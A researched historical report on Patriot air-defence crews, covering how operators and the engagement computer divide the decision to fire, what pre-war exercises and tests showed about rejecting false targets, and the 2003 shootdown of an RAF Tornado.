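# Patriot crews in tests and in combat: the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns

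## How a Patriot crew and its computer share the decision to fire

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, batteries of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In both cases the system had reported an incoming enemy missile where there was none, and nobody on the ground stopped the launch. The shootdowns raise the question of what anyone had measured beforehand about how well Patriot crews could recognise a false target and refuse to fire at it.

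A crew's ability to stop wrong engagements could be measured by its rejection rate. This is the share of false nominations, meaning wrong targets that the system puts forward for engagement, that the crew stops before a missile is launched. No known public source gives a rejection rate for Patriot crews from before the war. The available evidence is indirect, and interpreting it requires knowing which parts of the decision belonged to the crew and which to the computer.

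### The battery and its crew

Patriot began in the 1960s as a design for shooting down high-performance aircraft, and the Army activated the first battalion in 1982. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), the main components are a radar, an engagement control station, launchers and missiles. The radar can track more than 100 potential targets and has a range of more than 100 kilometres. Each launcher carries 4 to 16 missiles, depending on the type. Only the engagement control station is staffed. The crew sits in a shelter on the back of a truck and runs the radar and launchers remotely.

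Two people in the station fight the air battle, and a third handles communications. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes the first two jobs. The tactical control officer, typically a lieutenant or a warrant officer, is responsible for the station and for protecting friendly aircraft in its sector. The tactical control assistant, an enlisted soldier, switches the launchers from "standby" to "operate" and presses the "engage" switch. An older U.S. Army manual, *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), divides the work more sharply. The operator at one console starts and monitors engagements, while the operator at the other makes sure that the battery does not engage friendly aircraft.

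For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, trainers and evaluators. They call "friendly protect" the control officer's primary job, but their interviewees thought it inevitable that one person would sometimes have to do two people's work. They also found that a soldier who takes over a task without fully understanding it may fall back on the system's recommendation. The interviews took place long after 2003, so they show a weakness in the arrangement but not how often it mattered during the war.

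### From a radar return to a list of targets

When the radar detects an object in the sector it is searching, the weapons control computer opens a track, a running record of one object that the radar is supposedly following. From then on, the crew deals with the track. The object may be tens of kilometres away and out of sight, and nearly everything the consoles show about it comes from the track.

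The software then attaches two labels. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) phrases them as the questions "what is it?" and "whose is it?" Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and other air-defence systems. The first label, the classification, gives the type of object, such as an aircraft, a tactical ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. A tactical ballistic missile, Patriot's main target in 2003, is a short-range missile that follows a mostly unpowered arc. An anti-radiation missile homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself.

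The computer sorts objects using radar measurements. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes how it calculates altitude, speed and trajectory to distinguish types of missile and predict where they will land. The exact criteria are secret, but according to the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, the software applies "specific values and weights" that are entered while the crew sets up the system. The computer follows rules and thresholds that are largely fixed in advance. Its hardware was modest, with two processors each capable of about a million additions a second, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997).

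Hawley calls such a scheme "brittle". It works on the cases its designers foresaw but has little capacity for ambiguous ones, which are left to the operators to resolve, if they have the time and expertise.

The second label is the identification, or which side the object is on. Under the 1987 manual, it can be friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown or hostile. The best-known way to identify an aircraft is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. IFF has several modes, including the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. Identification also uses passive criteria, which need no reply from the aircraft. The battalion's database marks restricted zones and protection boundaries for friendly aircraft.

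A correct reply to an encrypted IFF query is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is more ambiguous. The track may be an enemy aircraft, a friendly one with a broken transponder or the wrong codes, or a missile, since missiles do not carry IFF transponders. The computer's first label is therefore important, because once it has classified a track as a missile, a missing reply no longer seems odd and the IFF check gives friendly pilots much less protection.

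Once both labels are in place, the software works out which tracks are hostile and threatening and ranks them in the order the battery should engage them. Both consoles show this list, called the "to-be-engaged queue". A false nomination is a wrong entry in the queue.

### What the crew can check and stop

The operators look at a map display covered in symbols. They can display friendly, unknown or hostile aircraft separately, and add altitudes, threat levels and predicted intercept points. To examine a track, an operator selects it with the cursor. According to the U.S. Army's 1997 manual, the operator can then send a new IFF query, open a table of data on the track, display its past flight path, assign it a different identity or drop it.

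There are also three overrides for an individual target, and they differ in how late they work:

- "Engage hold" forbids an automatic launch against the target.
- "Cease fire" stops the engagement but leaves any missile already in the air to carry on.
- "Hold fire" stops the engagement and also sends a destruct command to any missile in flight towards the target.

The crew can also put launchers into standby, which keeps them from firing at anything. So crews could refuse a target until the last seconds of a missile's flight. A late abort would not count towards the rejection rate as defined here, because the missile has already been launched, but it could still save an aircraft.

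An operator who has a button also needs a reason to press it. The data table and the flight-path history come from the same record that produced the wrong label. They can still expose an error, for instance when the path is unlike any missile's, but only to someone who knows what a missile's path should look like. Drzymala and colleagues report that most of their interviewees saw little difficulty in identifying tracks as long as crews followed procedure. They suggest that problems start when operators know too little about how different objects move, when the main communications fail, or when operators must handle several tracks, faults and orders at once.

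### The levels above the battery

Most of the evidence a battery gets from outside its own radar comes through the battalion. In the 1987 manual, a Patriot battalion has six firing batteries. Above them is the information and coordination central, a second shelter much like the first, where a tactical director and an assistant sit at two consoles. Its computer gathers tracks from the batteries, neighbouring battalions and higher headquarters, and resolves conflicts between them over an object's identity. The battalion can also start an engagement. In semi-automatic operation, the tactical director's assistant presses a switch, an alert appears at the chosen battery, and the soldier at that console acknowledges it and presses "engage".

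Protecting friends and shooting enemies are also handled separately between battalion and brigade. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a manual on air-defence weapons, describes two voice circuits between them. The tactical directors use one to settle identities, and their assistants use the other for engagements. The battalion centre also receives early-warning data and can link to Air Force systems, but a battery's own data link carries only Patriot's internal language. A battery that loses its connection to the battalion can keep fighting with voice contact alone or with no contact at all, but it loses most of its information from outside.

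Even when the links work, the battalion's control is limited. According to the 1997 manual, the battalion's computer chooses which targets the unit should engage and which battery should engage them, but only for targets other than tactical ballistic missiles. Drzymala and colleagues also write that the battalion centre has only a limited ability to affect an individual battery's system remotely.

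Army units with large missiles, including Patriot, are under the Air Force's operational control, as Hawley explains, and the Air Force grants or withholds the authority to engage. Under the 1997 manual, Patriot units were to expect tight central control whenever friendly air forces held air superiority, to prevent fratricide (killing one's own or allied forces by mistake). The manual also described a looser method, "management by exception", in which controllers step in to forbid an engagement instead of directing each one.

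A battery's weapons control status determines when it may fire. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly, and under "weapons tight" only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", the strictest status, it may fire only on a formal order or in self-defence. Because an anti-radiation missile counts as an attack on the battery, the self-defence exception can allow a crew to fire at a track labelled as one without approval from higher headquarters. The battery that hit the Tornado fired in self-defence at a track with that label.

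### Two modes, and why missiles favour the faster one

Patriot can complete this process in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies the track, identifies it, sends the IFF query and recommends a target, and a person then decides whether to press the switch and fire. This is an example of a confirm mode, in which a weapon fires only if a person approves the target. In automatic mode, the computer works through the queue and fires by itself unless a person stops it.

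The semi-automatic and automatic modes use the same radar, labels and overrides, but if the crew is distracted or undecided and does nothing, only the automatic mode fires. In semi-automatic mode, the crew can reject a false nomination simply by withholding approval, while in automatic mode someone has to notice the error and act on it before the launch.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. Hawley had worked on development studies for the system that supported this advice, at least against aircraft. Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to engage ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley, who is otherwise critical of the mode, accepts the reason for using it against missiles. Intercepting a ballistic missile is too complicated, and the time too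 short, for a person to take each step by hand, and a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that tried. The time is often too short to ask the Air Force for approval as well, so a missile threat leaves little room for either the crew's judgement or approval from above.

Patriot's automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, according to a systems engineer at Patriot's prime contractor whom Hawley asked about its origins. Safeguard was the first operational American anti-ballistic-missile system, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. It was built for nuclear war, where almost any risk was acceptable. After a person gave permission to start, the computer handled most of the engagement against warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, in crowded and ambiguous air where a wrong label is far more likely. Yet Hawley described the mode it inherited as mostly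 all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators could influence the logic while it ran.

The Safeguard origin story rests on Hawley's memory of one conversation, and he had argued against relying on the automatic mode years before the war. The complaint about leverage points has firmer support because it fits the Army's own manuals. The overrides stop an engagement outright, and the values used for classification are entered before the battle. An operator who doubted a classification could stop the engagement but had little means of changing how the computer weighed the evidence. The Army has since stopped using the automatic mode.

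### False tracks and misclassified tracks

A false nomination can arise in two ways. A misclassified track follows a real object but labels it as the wrong type. For example, a friendly jet descending towards its base may pass close to a battery at a speed and angle that fit the rules for an anti-radiation missile, so the computer labels it as one. A false track has no real object behind it. If two radars are close together, for instance, one may pick up the other's signals, and the computer may record the interference as a ballistic missile.

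Crews need different checks to catch a misclassified jet and a false track. The jet has a pilot, a radio and a transponder, so an IFF query may get a reply, and a controller elsewhere may know the flight. A false track cannot reply, but a crew wouldn't expect a real missile to reply either. The signs that the track is false are that no neighbouring radar has it and no early warning of a launch preceded it. Much of that evidence reaches a battery through the battalion, if it arrives in time.

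Even specialists blur the distinction between a misclassified aircraft and a false track. Graves and colleagues say that the system misclassified both aircraft in 2003, the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as an inbound missile. Hawley agrees about the Tornado but attributes the loss of the F/A-18 to a false track, showing a ballistic missile that did not exist. The difference matters when measuring a rejection rate, because a crew could become very good at spotting mislabelled aircraft in exercises without ever having practised on false tracks.

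## What exercises, tests and training showed before the war

The US military evaluated Patriot in exercises, joint tests, simulations and operational tests from the 1980s until the invasion, and some of the results were alarming. But no known public result includes both how many false nominations a crew saw and how many it stopped. Evaluators measured how well the radar and software worked, whether a procedure kept friendly aircraft safe, or how often a battery "shot" at its own side, without separating the crew's part from the computer's.

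### Green Flag, 1988 and 1989

Before Patriot, American fighters mostly kept to a "fighter engagement zone" and ground-based missiles to a separate "missile engagement zone" around whatever they were protecting. Patriot disrupted this arrangement because its missiles could reach far into the fighters' airspace.

According to the news agency UPI, one of the Air Force's Green Flag training exercises in 1988 simulated a battle with both IFF and radio jammed. When friendly jets strayed from the fighter zone into the missile zone, Patriot batteries "fired on" them 50% of the time. With IFF restored, the figure fell to 6%. The numbers come from Jeffrey Chlebowski, a retired Marine major who studied Patriot's friendly-fire history for a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School.

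The original source of Chlebowski's figures was probably a Secret report on an exercise called Green Flag 88-3, which the Air Force's Tactical Air Warfare Center produced in September 1988. Grosvenor (1991), an Air Force major at the Army's staff college, listed the report in the bibliography of the monograph *Joint Engagement Zone (JEZ)*. Grosvenor left out specific results to keep the monograph unclassified, but wrote that in both 88-3 and the next year's Green Flag 89-4, fratricide rose and ground units used more missiles when ground-based missiles and friendly fighters shared airspace. This supports the direction of Chlebowski's figures but doesn't confirm their size.

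The crews' rejection rate cannbe calculated from the 50% alone, because UPI does not give the share of straying friendly jets that the computers nominated as targets. Let *n* be that share, and *f* the share that the batteries fired on. If the batteries fired only at nominated targets, the crews rejected 1 − *f*/*n* of the false nominations. With *f* at 50%, they rejected half if *n* was 100%, one in six if *n* was 60%, and none if *n* was 50%. With *f* at 6%, the rejection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 94%.

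Between the two Green Flag runs, restoring IFF removed 88% of the simulated shootings, so most of the protection came from the coded reply. Some of that protection may have worked through the crews and some through the software, which could keep a friendly jet out of the queue. The batteries apparently recognized the jets as aircraft and only had to decide whether they were friendly. The exercise therefore does not show what a crew would do with a jet that the computer had labelled as a missile, since nobody expects a missile to send a reply.

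The 6% also depended on IFF that worked. Seven years later, in a study of combat identification, the Defense Science Board (1996), a committee that advises the US Defense Secretary, heard conflicting accounts of how well the military's main IFF system, the Mark XII, performed in the field. It called for a thorough evaluation, both on the bench and in the field. The problem remained in 2003, when an Army lessons-learned briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, noted that "past exercises and tests" in the region had positively identified too few aircraft. Transponders had jammed because too many radars were querying them at once. UPI also found an Army maintenance flier asking Patriot crews to keep their feet away from the IFF equipment, which they had a history of kicking by accident.

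Green Flag 89-4 is the exercise best described in public sources. According to Grosvenor, a combined battalion of Patriot and older Hawk missiles faced up to 43 friendly aircraft and no more than 10 playing the enemy. About 35 of the friendly aircraft crossed the front line, and the "enemy" attacked them on the way to their targets and back. A battery that fired without telling the two sides apart would mostly hit friendly aircraft.

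That made 89-4 a good setting for studying how crews told friend from enemy, but its planners wanted to evaluate new identification technology and the procedures for using it. They hoped that sensors would positively identify hostile aircraft, so that a battery would no longer have to treat the lack of a friendly reply as a sign that an aircraft was hostile. One attraction, according to a report that Grosvenor quotes, was that operators would have much less identification work to do. There was no published measurement of how well crews were already doing that work.

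### Restraint in the 1991 Gulf War

Patriot was used in war between these exercises and the larger joint tests that followed, and it did not fire on any allied aircraft, probably mainly because the rules of engagement were strict. UPI, citing published reports, says the batteries were under "weapons hold", while the Defense Science Board describes American surface-to-air missiles in general as "weapons tight" against aircraft. Under either rule, a crew was not allowed to fire on an aircraft merely because it had failed to identify itself, so an operator's mistake about a track did not necessarily lead to a shootdown.

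Commanders could use such rules because the Iraqi air force posed little threat. According to the Defense Science Board, most people agreed that fratricide from the ground and sea could have been serious if Iraqi aircraft had forced commanders to release their missiles.

*Introduction and Historical Perspective*, a chapter in a 1992 newsletter from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, described "widespread disregard" for air-defence control measures during the 1991 Gulf War. It said only the "great professional restraint" of air defenders had prevented attacks on coalition aircraft, and warned that this restraint might not hold against an enemy with a significant air force.

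This is the closest thing in the pre-war record to praise for people rejecting bad targets, but the evidence is very thin. The chapter gives neither the number of close calls nor the weapons involved. The weapon matters because air defenders with short-range missiles can often see the aircraft, while a Patriot crew in its shelter cannot. The chapter also doesn't separate the judgement of individual crews from the effect of the rules they were under.

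The strict rules also had a gap, because they protected only targets that the computer classified as aircraft, while crews were using the automatic mode against Scuds. They would not have protected a friendly jet that the computer misclassified as a ballistic missile. There is no public sign that this happened in 1991, but the absence of accidents was no reason to think that a crew would have caught the error.

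### The joint tests of the early 1990s

If Patriot and friendly fighters could safely use the same airspace, commanders would no longer have to choose between them. The Office of the Secretary of Defense therefore set up a long joint test of a "joint engagement zone", in which both could shoot. In June 1990 General Norman Schwarzkopf, who would soon command the coalition in the Gulf, sent a message expressing his command's "special interest" in it. Grosvenor's monograph opens with an imagined battle in August 1996, in which such a zone has already "worked well in numerous training exercises" and helps defeat a huge air raid with no losses to friendly fire.

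The real tests went badly. The Defense Science Board reports simulated fratricide of more than 30% in some cases. UPI describes a test in August 1993 that put Patriot and other air-defence systems into airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, called the results "disturbing" and wrote that attempts to coordinate fighters and missiles in the same airspace had led to "unacceptably high levels" of simulated fratricide. The Board and UPI may well be describing the same tests, so their accounts should not count as two independent findings. Grosvenor expected the joint programme to finish in fiscal year 1994, and an August 1993 test of shared airspace would fit into it.

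The Defense Science Board thought that levels such as 30% were too high to be realistic in absolute terms. In its view, a concept as complex as the joint engagement zone was bound to perform poorly if nobody had practised and refined it. This is a fair reason not to treat 30% as a forecast. But it also means that the safety of friendly aircraft depended heavily on rehearsal, and an invasion would bring together units, allies and procedures that had rarely been rehearsed together.

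The 30% figure also depends on the firing rules used in the test. The board illustrated this with a pair of curves. If commanders forbid all firing, they cause no fratricide but lose many people to the enemy. As they loosen the rules, losses to the enemy fall and losses to friendly fire rise, so total casualties are lowest somewhere in between. The same crews with the same equipment would therefore show a higher rate of simulated fratricide under loose rules than under strict ones. Without knowing the rules of each trial, it is impossible to say how much of the 30% reflects the crews.

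Much of the trouble originated outside the Patriot batteries. Philip Coyle, who ran the Pentagon's operational testing in the 1990s, told Government Executive that joint tests from early in the decade had exposed communications problems in telling friend from foe. In an official report in 1995, he had traced some of the difficulties to the services' use of different message formats, standards, terminology and algorithms for matching one radar's tracks with another's. The National Research Council said that an aircraft became more vulnerable every time its pilot switched from one air controller to another. These findings about networks and procedures help explain why a Patriot crew might lack the evidence it needed to reject a target, but they do not show what the crew would have done with that evidence.

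The joint tests helped prompt a new series of combat-identification trials, the first of which took place in September 1995. The Defense Science Board wanted to strengthen the series and spend another $25 million a year on test support. It also asked for better training, but it found "no crisis" in combat identification. It argued that as sources of identification multiplied, combining them was becoming too much for people, and automated procedures would have to take over some of the work. It said little about checking whether operators would notice when the automation was wrong.

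### Waiting sixty seconds

A group of simulation specialists studied whether a procedure could protect friendly aircraft when IFF failed. They presented their results at a 1995 workshop at White Sands Missile Range, New Mexico, and UPI summarised them after the shootdowns.

In the simulation, friendly aircraft within Patriot's range sometimes strayed from their expected flight paths, each time for between 30 and 79 seconds. Hostile aircraft also departed from these paths, but always for at least 90 seconds. The specialists concluded that waiting 60 seconds after acquiring a target before firing would reduce the likelihood of fratricide by 86% without letting any additional hostile aircraft through.

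If the crew waits a minute before engaging, a friendly pilot who drifts off course for 40 seconds will be back on the expected path in time, and the crew can let the aircraft go. A friendly pilot who drifts for 70 seconds is still in danger. A hostile aircraft will still be off the path after a minute, so the crew can engage it. On these numbers, a wait of 80 seconds would have separated the two groups perfectly, but that result depends heavily on the simulated flight paths. Real enemies may fly along a friendly corridor on purpose, and a damaged friendly aircraft may stay out of one for much longer than 79 seconds.

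The study's 86% figure is the benefit of a delay that the simulation assumed someone would observe. UPI noted that the delay needs a "man in the loop" to hold fire while trying to identify the target. There is no sign that the specialists put soldiers at a console to test whether they would hold fire for a minute while under attack.

The rule could work only for targets that the crew believed to be aircraft, because a crew would not wait a minute to see whether an incoming ballistic missile corrected its course. The decision that led to the loss of the Tornado took less than 10 seconds, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Once the computer had misclassified a friendly jet as a missile, a crew would have had to catch the error in a fraction of the time that the study recommended.

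### Operational tests of the upgraded Patriot

After the Gulf War, the Pentagon spent about $3 billion to improve Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles. The main upgrade was PAC-3 (Patriot Advanced Capability-3), which reached the Army in three stages, or "configurations". Each brought new hardware and software, and one might expect the tests of these changes to give an error rate for classification.

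The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviews such programmes every year. Its entry for fiscal year 1998, *PATRIOT PAC-3 Missile System*, describes an operational test of Configuration 2 at White Sands and at Fort Bliss, Texas, in May and June 1996. The test had three parts: a simulation that fed artificial targets to real Patriot equipment, field exercises by a battalion, and missile firings in several simultaneous engagements.

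Configuration 2 included software to defend the battery against anti-radiation missiles. In 2003, a Patriot computer mistook the Tornado for this type of missile. The 1996 test was therefore a good opportunity to measure how often Patriot made this mistake with friendly jets and how often the operators noticed. DOT&E calls the test successful but gives no error rate for classification and does not say who sat at the consoles. Crews must have taken part in the field exercises, and operational tests are supposed to use ordinary soldiers, but the published account gives no basis for judging their decisions.

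DOT&E recorded no dedicated operational test in fiscal year 1998, but the developers completed a qualification test of a radar upgrade intended to improve classification and identification. The test led to a decision to field the upgrade, though the report again gives no error rate. DOT&E's main concerns were the missile's seeker, faulty electronic parts and a delay to the first intercept attempt. For future trials, it wanted to combine live firings with simulation to see how Patriot coped with many threats for each interceptor. That was sensible for a missile-defence system, but it put much more emphasis on whether Patriot could engage enough targets than on whether it would engage the wrong ones.

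UPI reported that operational testing in 1999 found that the PAC-3 radar failed 2.4 times as often as expected, and that later testing showed the problem was under control. The figure appears to concern equipment reliability, and a radar that is working properly can still supply data that leads the system to misidentify an aircraft.

Shortly before the invasion, Brigadier General Howard Bromberg, the senior air-defence commander in Kuwait, told a Dallas television reporter that he had been involved in testing the new missile and was comfortable with it after "numerous test shots". The interview appears in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs 2004), an account by a journalist who was embedded with a Patriot battalion. Test shots are good evidence that a missile can hit what the crew fires at, but they provide little evidence of the crew's ability to hold fire, because everyone at the range knows that the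 target is there and that the purpose is to hit it.

Hawley's 2007 review reports that a series of operational tests had indicated that Patriot's automated engagement logic was prone to misclassify tracks. Hawley does not name the tests or give any rates. If this is right, the weakness that killed two airmen in the Tornado was documented before the war. The developers did not fully correct it in later software, and warnings about it did not reach operator training, tactics or unit procedures.

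That finding concerns the machine, but Hawley also reviewed two decades of reports from MANPRINT, the Army programme meant to ensure that soldiers can operate their equipment. The early assessments dealt with controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. Patriot became far more automated, but the assessment methods barely changed. Questionnaires are a poor way to measure how many false nominations a crew would miss, because soldiers can't report mistakes they didn't notice.

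Some problems with human performance began to appear in the test results. Hawley found that the usual response was to call them isolated training issues that the Army could fix later, and most were not fixed. Meanwhile, everyone assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors, without testing whether they could.

### How crews trained and qualified

The training meant to solve these problems consisted largely of drill. According to Hawley, the Army taught the air battle in much the same way as it taught soldiers to pack up a battery, move it and set it up again. Drill suits moving a battery because the steps are the same each time and an instructor can see whether a soldier has done them properly. Deciding whether to believe a label on a screen is different, because the cases that matter most do not follow the usual pattern.

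Evaluation followed the same approach. Individuals and units qualified by performing routine drills satisfactorily, which led crews and their commanders to believe they were ready for combat. Hawley calls this "experiosclerosis", a term from the researchers Klein and Pierce for hardened habits that people mistake for expertise. The Army's board of inquiry into the shootdowns criticised "rote drills" that left little room for judgement. It concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

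The Royal Air Force board that investigated the loss of the Tornado came to a similar view. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) summarises the board's findings as shortcomings in training certification and an unrealistic training environment. The two boards' agreement carries some weight because they served different armed forces with different interests in the outcome. However, both judged the training after they knew what had happened, and neither was reporting a test score.

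Shukla also quotes an unnamed Army platoon leader from a Patriot unit, who thought the simulated air battles had too much going on at once. "All it trains you to do is just react," the officer complained, while the real situation was "more complicated than that". This is one person's opinion, but it points to a flaw that would affect any certification built on such battles. If every missile symbol in an exercise stands for a real missile, a crew that fires at all of them immediately will get full marks, while a crew that checks each one first can at best match that score and will do worse if speed counts. Examiners therefore can't tell from the results whether a crew has good judgement or believes whatever is on the screen, and over time the exercises may teach crews with good judgement to stop checking.

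Tactical control officers were responsible for protecting friendly aircraft, but their training, like the upgrades, focused mainly on ballistic missiles. According to the Army's 2003 lessons-learned briefing, this had been the case for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied". An officer who had followed a jet for several minutes, and knew how jets usually move when returning to base, would have reason to doubt a sudden missile label. Practising mainly on missiles would make an officer more likely to see the missile they expected.

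Hawley describes an organisational culture that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". This culture drew confidence from Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 and included a belief that the computer would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Operational tests had already shown that it could, but the operators either had not learned of this or had learned of it and changed little.

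Even Patriot's reported success against Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War was doubtful. According to UPI, the Pentagon first claimed 41 hits on 42 targeted Scuds, then reduced its estimate to 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, put the rate closer to 9%. These figures all measure how often Patriot hit real missiles. A system can hit every real missile and still display false ones, so the hit rate would not have helped crews judge how far to trust a missile symbol.

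Experienced soldiers might have made up for weak training, but Hawley writes that the air-defence branch traditionally assigned inexperienced people to key positions, both in the battery's engagement control station and at the battalion, which a battery would consult about a doubtful track. Hawley gives no figures for length of service and describes the practice as long-standing, so this is not evidence that the crews of 2003 were less experienced than those of 1991.

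The Army could measure friendly fire in training. At the National Training Center in California, where ground units fight mock battles with lasers instead of ammunition, computers recorded who had shot at whom. Using records from 1986 to 1990, the Center for Army Lessons Learned reported that up to 10.9% of attempted engagements were against friendly forces under some conditions. The Rand Corporation, a research organisation, studied what would have prevented these mistakes. It found that half of the vehicles that fired on their own side could have avoided it had they known where their sister units were. Another 33% would have needed the position of individual or isolated friendly vehicles, and the remaining 16% some form of IFF. No known public study of Patriot examines each wrong engagement to work out what information would have led the crew to stop it.

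The largest gap in the training was the lack of practice with false tracks. Riggs spent the weeks before the invasion in Kuwait with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, and saw false tracks appear on its screens. Commanders and soldiers told him they had never seen anything like them before they arrived. In briefings he attended, the on-site trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, explained that he could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice.

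This was one reporter's experience of one battalion, but he was in the room, and his account fits Hawley's finding that warnings failed to reach the operators. Even a trainer who knew exactly what the crews needed had no way to give it to them. Riggs describes soldiers struggling to work out for themselves how a false missile track differed from a real one, while they were being told in daily intelligence briefings to expect a missile attack.

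## The British Tornado: a real aircraft classified as a missile

Patriot's first friendly-fire victim in the war was a Royal Air Force Tornado on its way home. The radar was tracking a real aircraft, but the computer had misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew accepted the classification and fired.

The fullest public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the RAF board of inquiry. The board worked in parallel with US Army investigators, whose reports remain classified. It had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

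### The flight home and the launch

ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados flying in a larger group of coalition aircraft. The ground crew had checked its IFF before engine start and found it working. After the mission over Iraq, the pilot and navigator returned to Kuwaiti airspace, ran through their checks and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), the pilot had just begun to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died instantly, and neither had tried to eject.

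The Patriot battery was there mainly to protect ground troops from missile attack. Its crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed against such a missile.

Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the jet met the criteria for one as it started its descent into Ali Al Salem. The programmers had based those criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on what Iraq was known to have.

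The computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for identifying hostile missiles. The crew's IFF query therefore added little to the computer's classification, though the crew may have seen it as a separate check. The board concluded that an encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

### Why nobody recognised the aircraft

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. Some power failures might not show up in the cockpit, so the switches could look right when the set was not working. The fault may have lasted for hours, because the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF query during the mission. A British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not reported a problem. The board ruled out the possibility that the navigator had switched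 the set off, by accident or on purpose.

The battery could have tried the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, but it had not loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor because it made the accident more likely. It is unclear how much the codes would have helped with this aircraft, because if its power supply had failed, it probably would not have responded on Mode 1 either.

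The missing communications equipment may have mattered more. The battery's own set was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links. The crew therefore lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which the board believed would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The poor connection might also explain why they had trouble getting the Mode 1 codes.

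According to McCarthy (2013), in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology master's thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, the battery therefore depended on Mode 4 alone for identification and had no backup when Mode 4 failed.

### The board's eight contributory factors

The board named eight contributory factors and did not rank them. They can be sorted by where the weakness lay:

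| Where | Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Classification criteria | Too broad for the threat from Iraq |
| Machine | Autonomous operation | No communications suite, and so a poor picture of the airspace |
| Machine | Patriot IFF procedures | Mode 4 worked, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes |
| Crew | Rules of engagement | Too weak to protect a friendly aircraft from misclassification and attack |
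| Crew | Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system |
| Aircraft | ZG710's IFF | A fault that the aircrew did not know about |
| Aircraft | Orders and instructions | Misleading guidance on flying without IFF |
| Airspace planning | Routing and control measures | Procedures that ignored the batteries' positions and missile arcs |

Some of these could go in more than one group. The missing Mode 1 codes, for instance, were as much a failure of organisation as of equipment. Other people had written the rules of engagement and designed the training, so neither entry under "crew" is a mistake by the people in the shelter.

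The Tornado's crew had also followed their instructions, flying at the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. A procedure existed for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew thought theirs was working and so had no reason to use it. The board believed that ZG710 might have taken a different route if the planners had considered the Patriots' positions and range. Responsibility was split between the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, which coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, and the land commander in Kuwait, who held operational command of the Army's batteries. The board found that planning and communication had broken down despite the presence of liaison officers at both headquarters.

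Safe corridors were supposed to protect aircraft like ZG710. In FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, Captain Ben Martinez, who commanded a Patriot battery, explained that a crew could not engage an unknown aircraft in a corridor even if its IFF had failed. An airborne early-warning aircraft or the air operations centre was then supposed to identify it. But once ZG710 was labelled an anti-radiation missile, the self-defence rules applied instead.

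### Central Command's finding

US Central Command, which ran the war, announced the result of its investigation on 14 May 2004. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

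According to the British account, too, the crew obeyed the rules, but the two governments explained the accident differently. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder. On the same day, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the accident had no single cause, and listed Patriot's wide classification criteria and weak rules of engagement along with the failed IFF. Five of the board's eight factors concern Patriot or the way the Army used it. Given what the board said about a Mode 4 reply, the transponder failure was probably necessary for the accident, but it was not sufficient, because an aircraft that did not reply still had to fit the missile criteria and a crew still had to fire.

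If the crew followed every rule and still shot down a friendly aircraft, checking whether crews follow procedure is a poor way to measure how well they reject false targets. Commanders evidently saw the problem, because they changed the firing procedure before the next shootdown.

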